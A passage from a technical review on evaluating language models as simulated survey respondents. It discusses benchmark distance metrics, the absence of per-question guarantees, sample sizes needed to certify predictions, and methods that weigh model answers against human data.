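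In SimBench, if a uniform guess is 0.3 from the human distribution, one point of score is a difference of 0.003 in distance, which is detectable only by averaging over thousands of questions. In CogGym, comparing two halves of the participants gives a direct estimate of the noise. Each half has only half the answers, so this estimate overstates the error in the full data. The best models' 0.10 on text is therefore a real shortfall.

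The limits matter most for small groups. Ma and colleagues include any demographic group with at least 50 answers to a question. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) instead chooses groups and questions so that each combination has enough people, and always estimates the human distribution from the full dataset.

### Average matches and guarantees

These benchmarks report average distances, which do not provide a KWIK guarantee. An average distance of 0.1 could mean an error of 0.1 on every question, or perfect predictions on 90% of questions and completely wrong ones on the rest. The distributions GPT-4o wrote had an average distance of 0.22 from the Pew results, but 0.34 on the 25 questions it described worst. Jang and colleagues point out that nobody can check the model's accuracy in advance for a new population without survey data.

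A predictor can also have a low average divergence without distinguishing between groups of people. Ma and colleagues tested one that gives every demographic group the overall distribution of answers to the question. Its average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the groups' real answers was 0.007, compared with 0.104 for a model trained with exact-match rewards. The trained model did predict differences between groups, and these had a correlation of 0.30 with the real differences. The researchers' own method rewards answers that a group gives more often than the model does. It reduced the divergence from 0.104 to 0.068 and raised the correlation to 0.33, with about the same accuracy on individual answers.

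Surveys usually record one answer per person, so they measure variation between people rather than within one person. A 70/30 result could come from a population in which 70% would always pick A and 30% always B. A model that gives everyone a 70% chance of picking A matches the survey, but its probability is off by 0.3 for each person in the first group and by 0.7 for each in the second. Centaur's training data are more useful here because they contain many successive choices by the same participant.

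Checking every prediction would take far more human data than these benchmarks use. Suppose a model predicts the answers to 100 questions with five options each, and a researcher wants 95% confidence that all 100 predictions are within 0.1 of the truth. The researcher can check that the predictions are within 0.05 of the observed frequencies, but also needs enough data for those frequencies to be within 0.05 of the truth, which takes 2,214 answers per question. Learning all 100 distributions to within 0.1 from human answers alone takes 554 per question, so for a fixed list of questions, asking people directly takes fewer answers than certifying the model this way.

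Some recent methods limit how much they rely on a model's answers according to its past accuracy. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) chooses how many simulated answers to use so that the resulting confidence intervals remain reliable. Suppose a model picks A 60% of the time and people pick it 70% of the time. With up to about 92 simulated answers, an ordinary 95% interval around 60% is wide enough to include 70%. With 1,000, the interval would be too narrow to include it. For yes-or-no questions, the paper interprets the chosen number as the number of real respondents the model is worth.

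*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) is closer to deferral. It gives a method for deciding how many people to ask about each question in a new survey, given a limited budget and a record of past questions that both people and the model answered. But the researcher sets these numbers when designing the survey, not as each input arrives.
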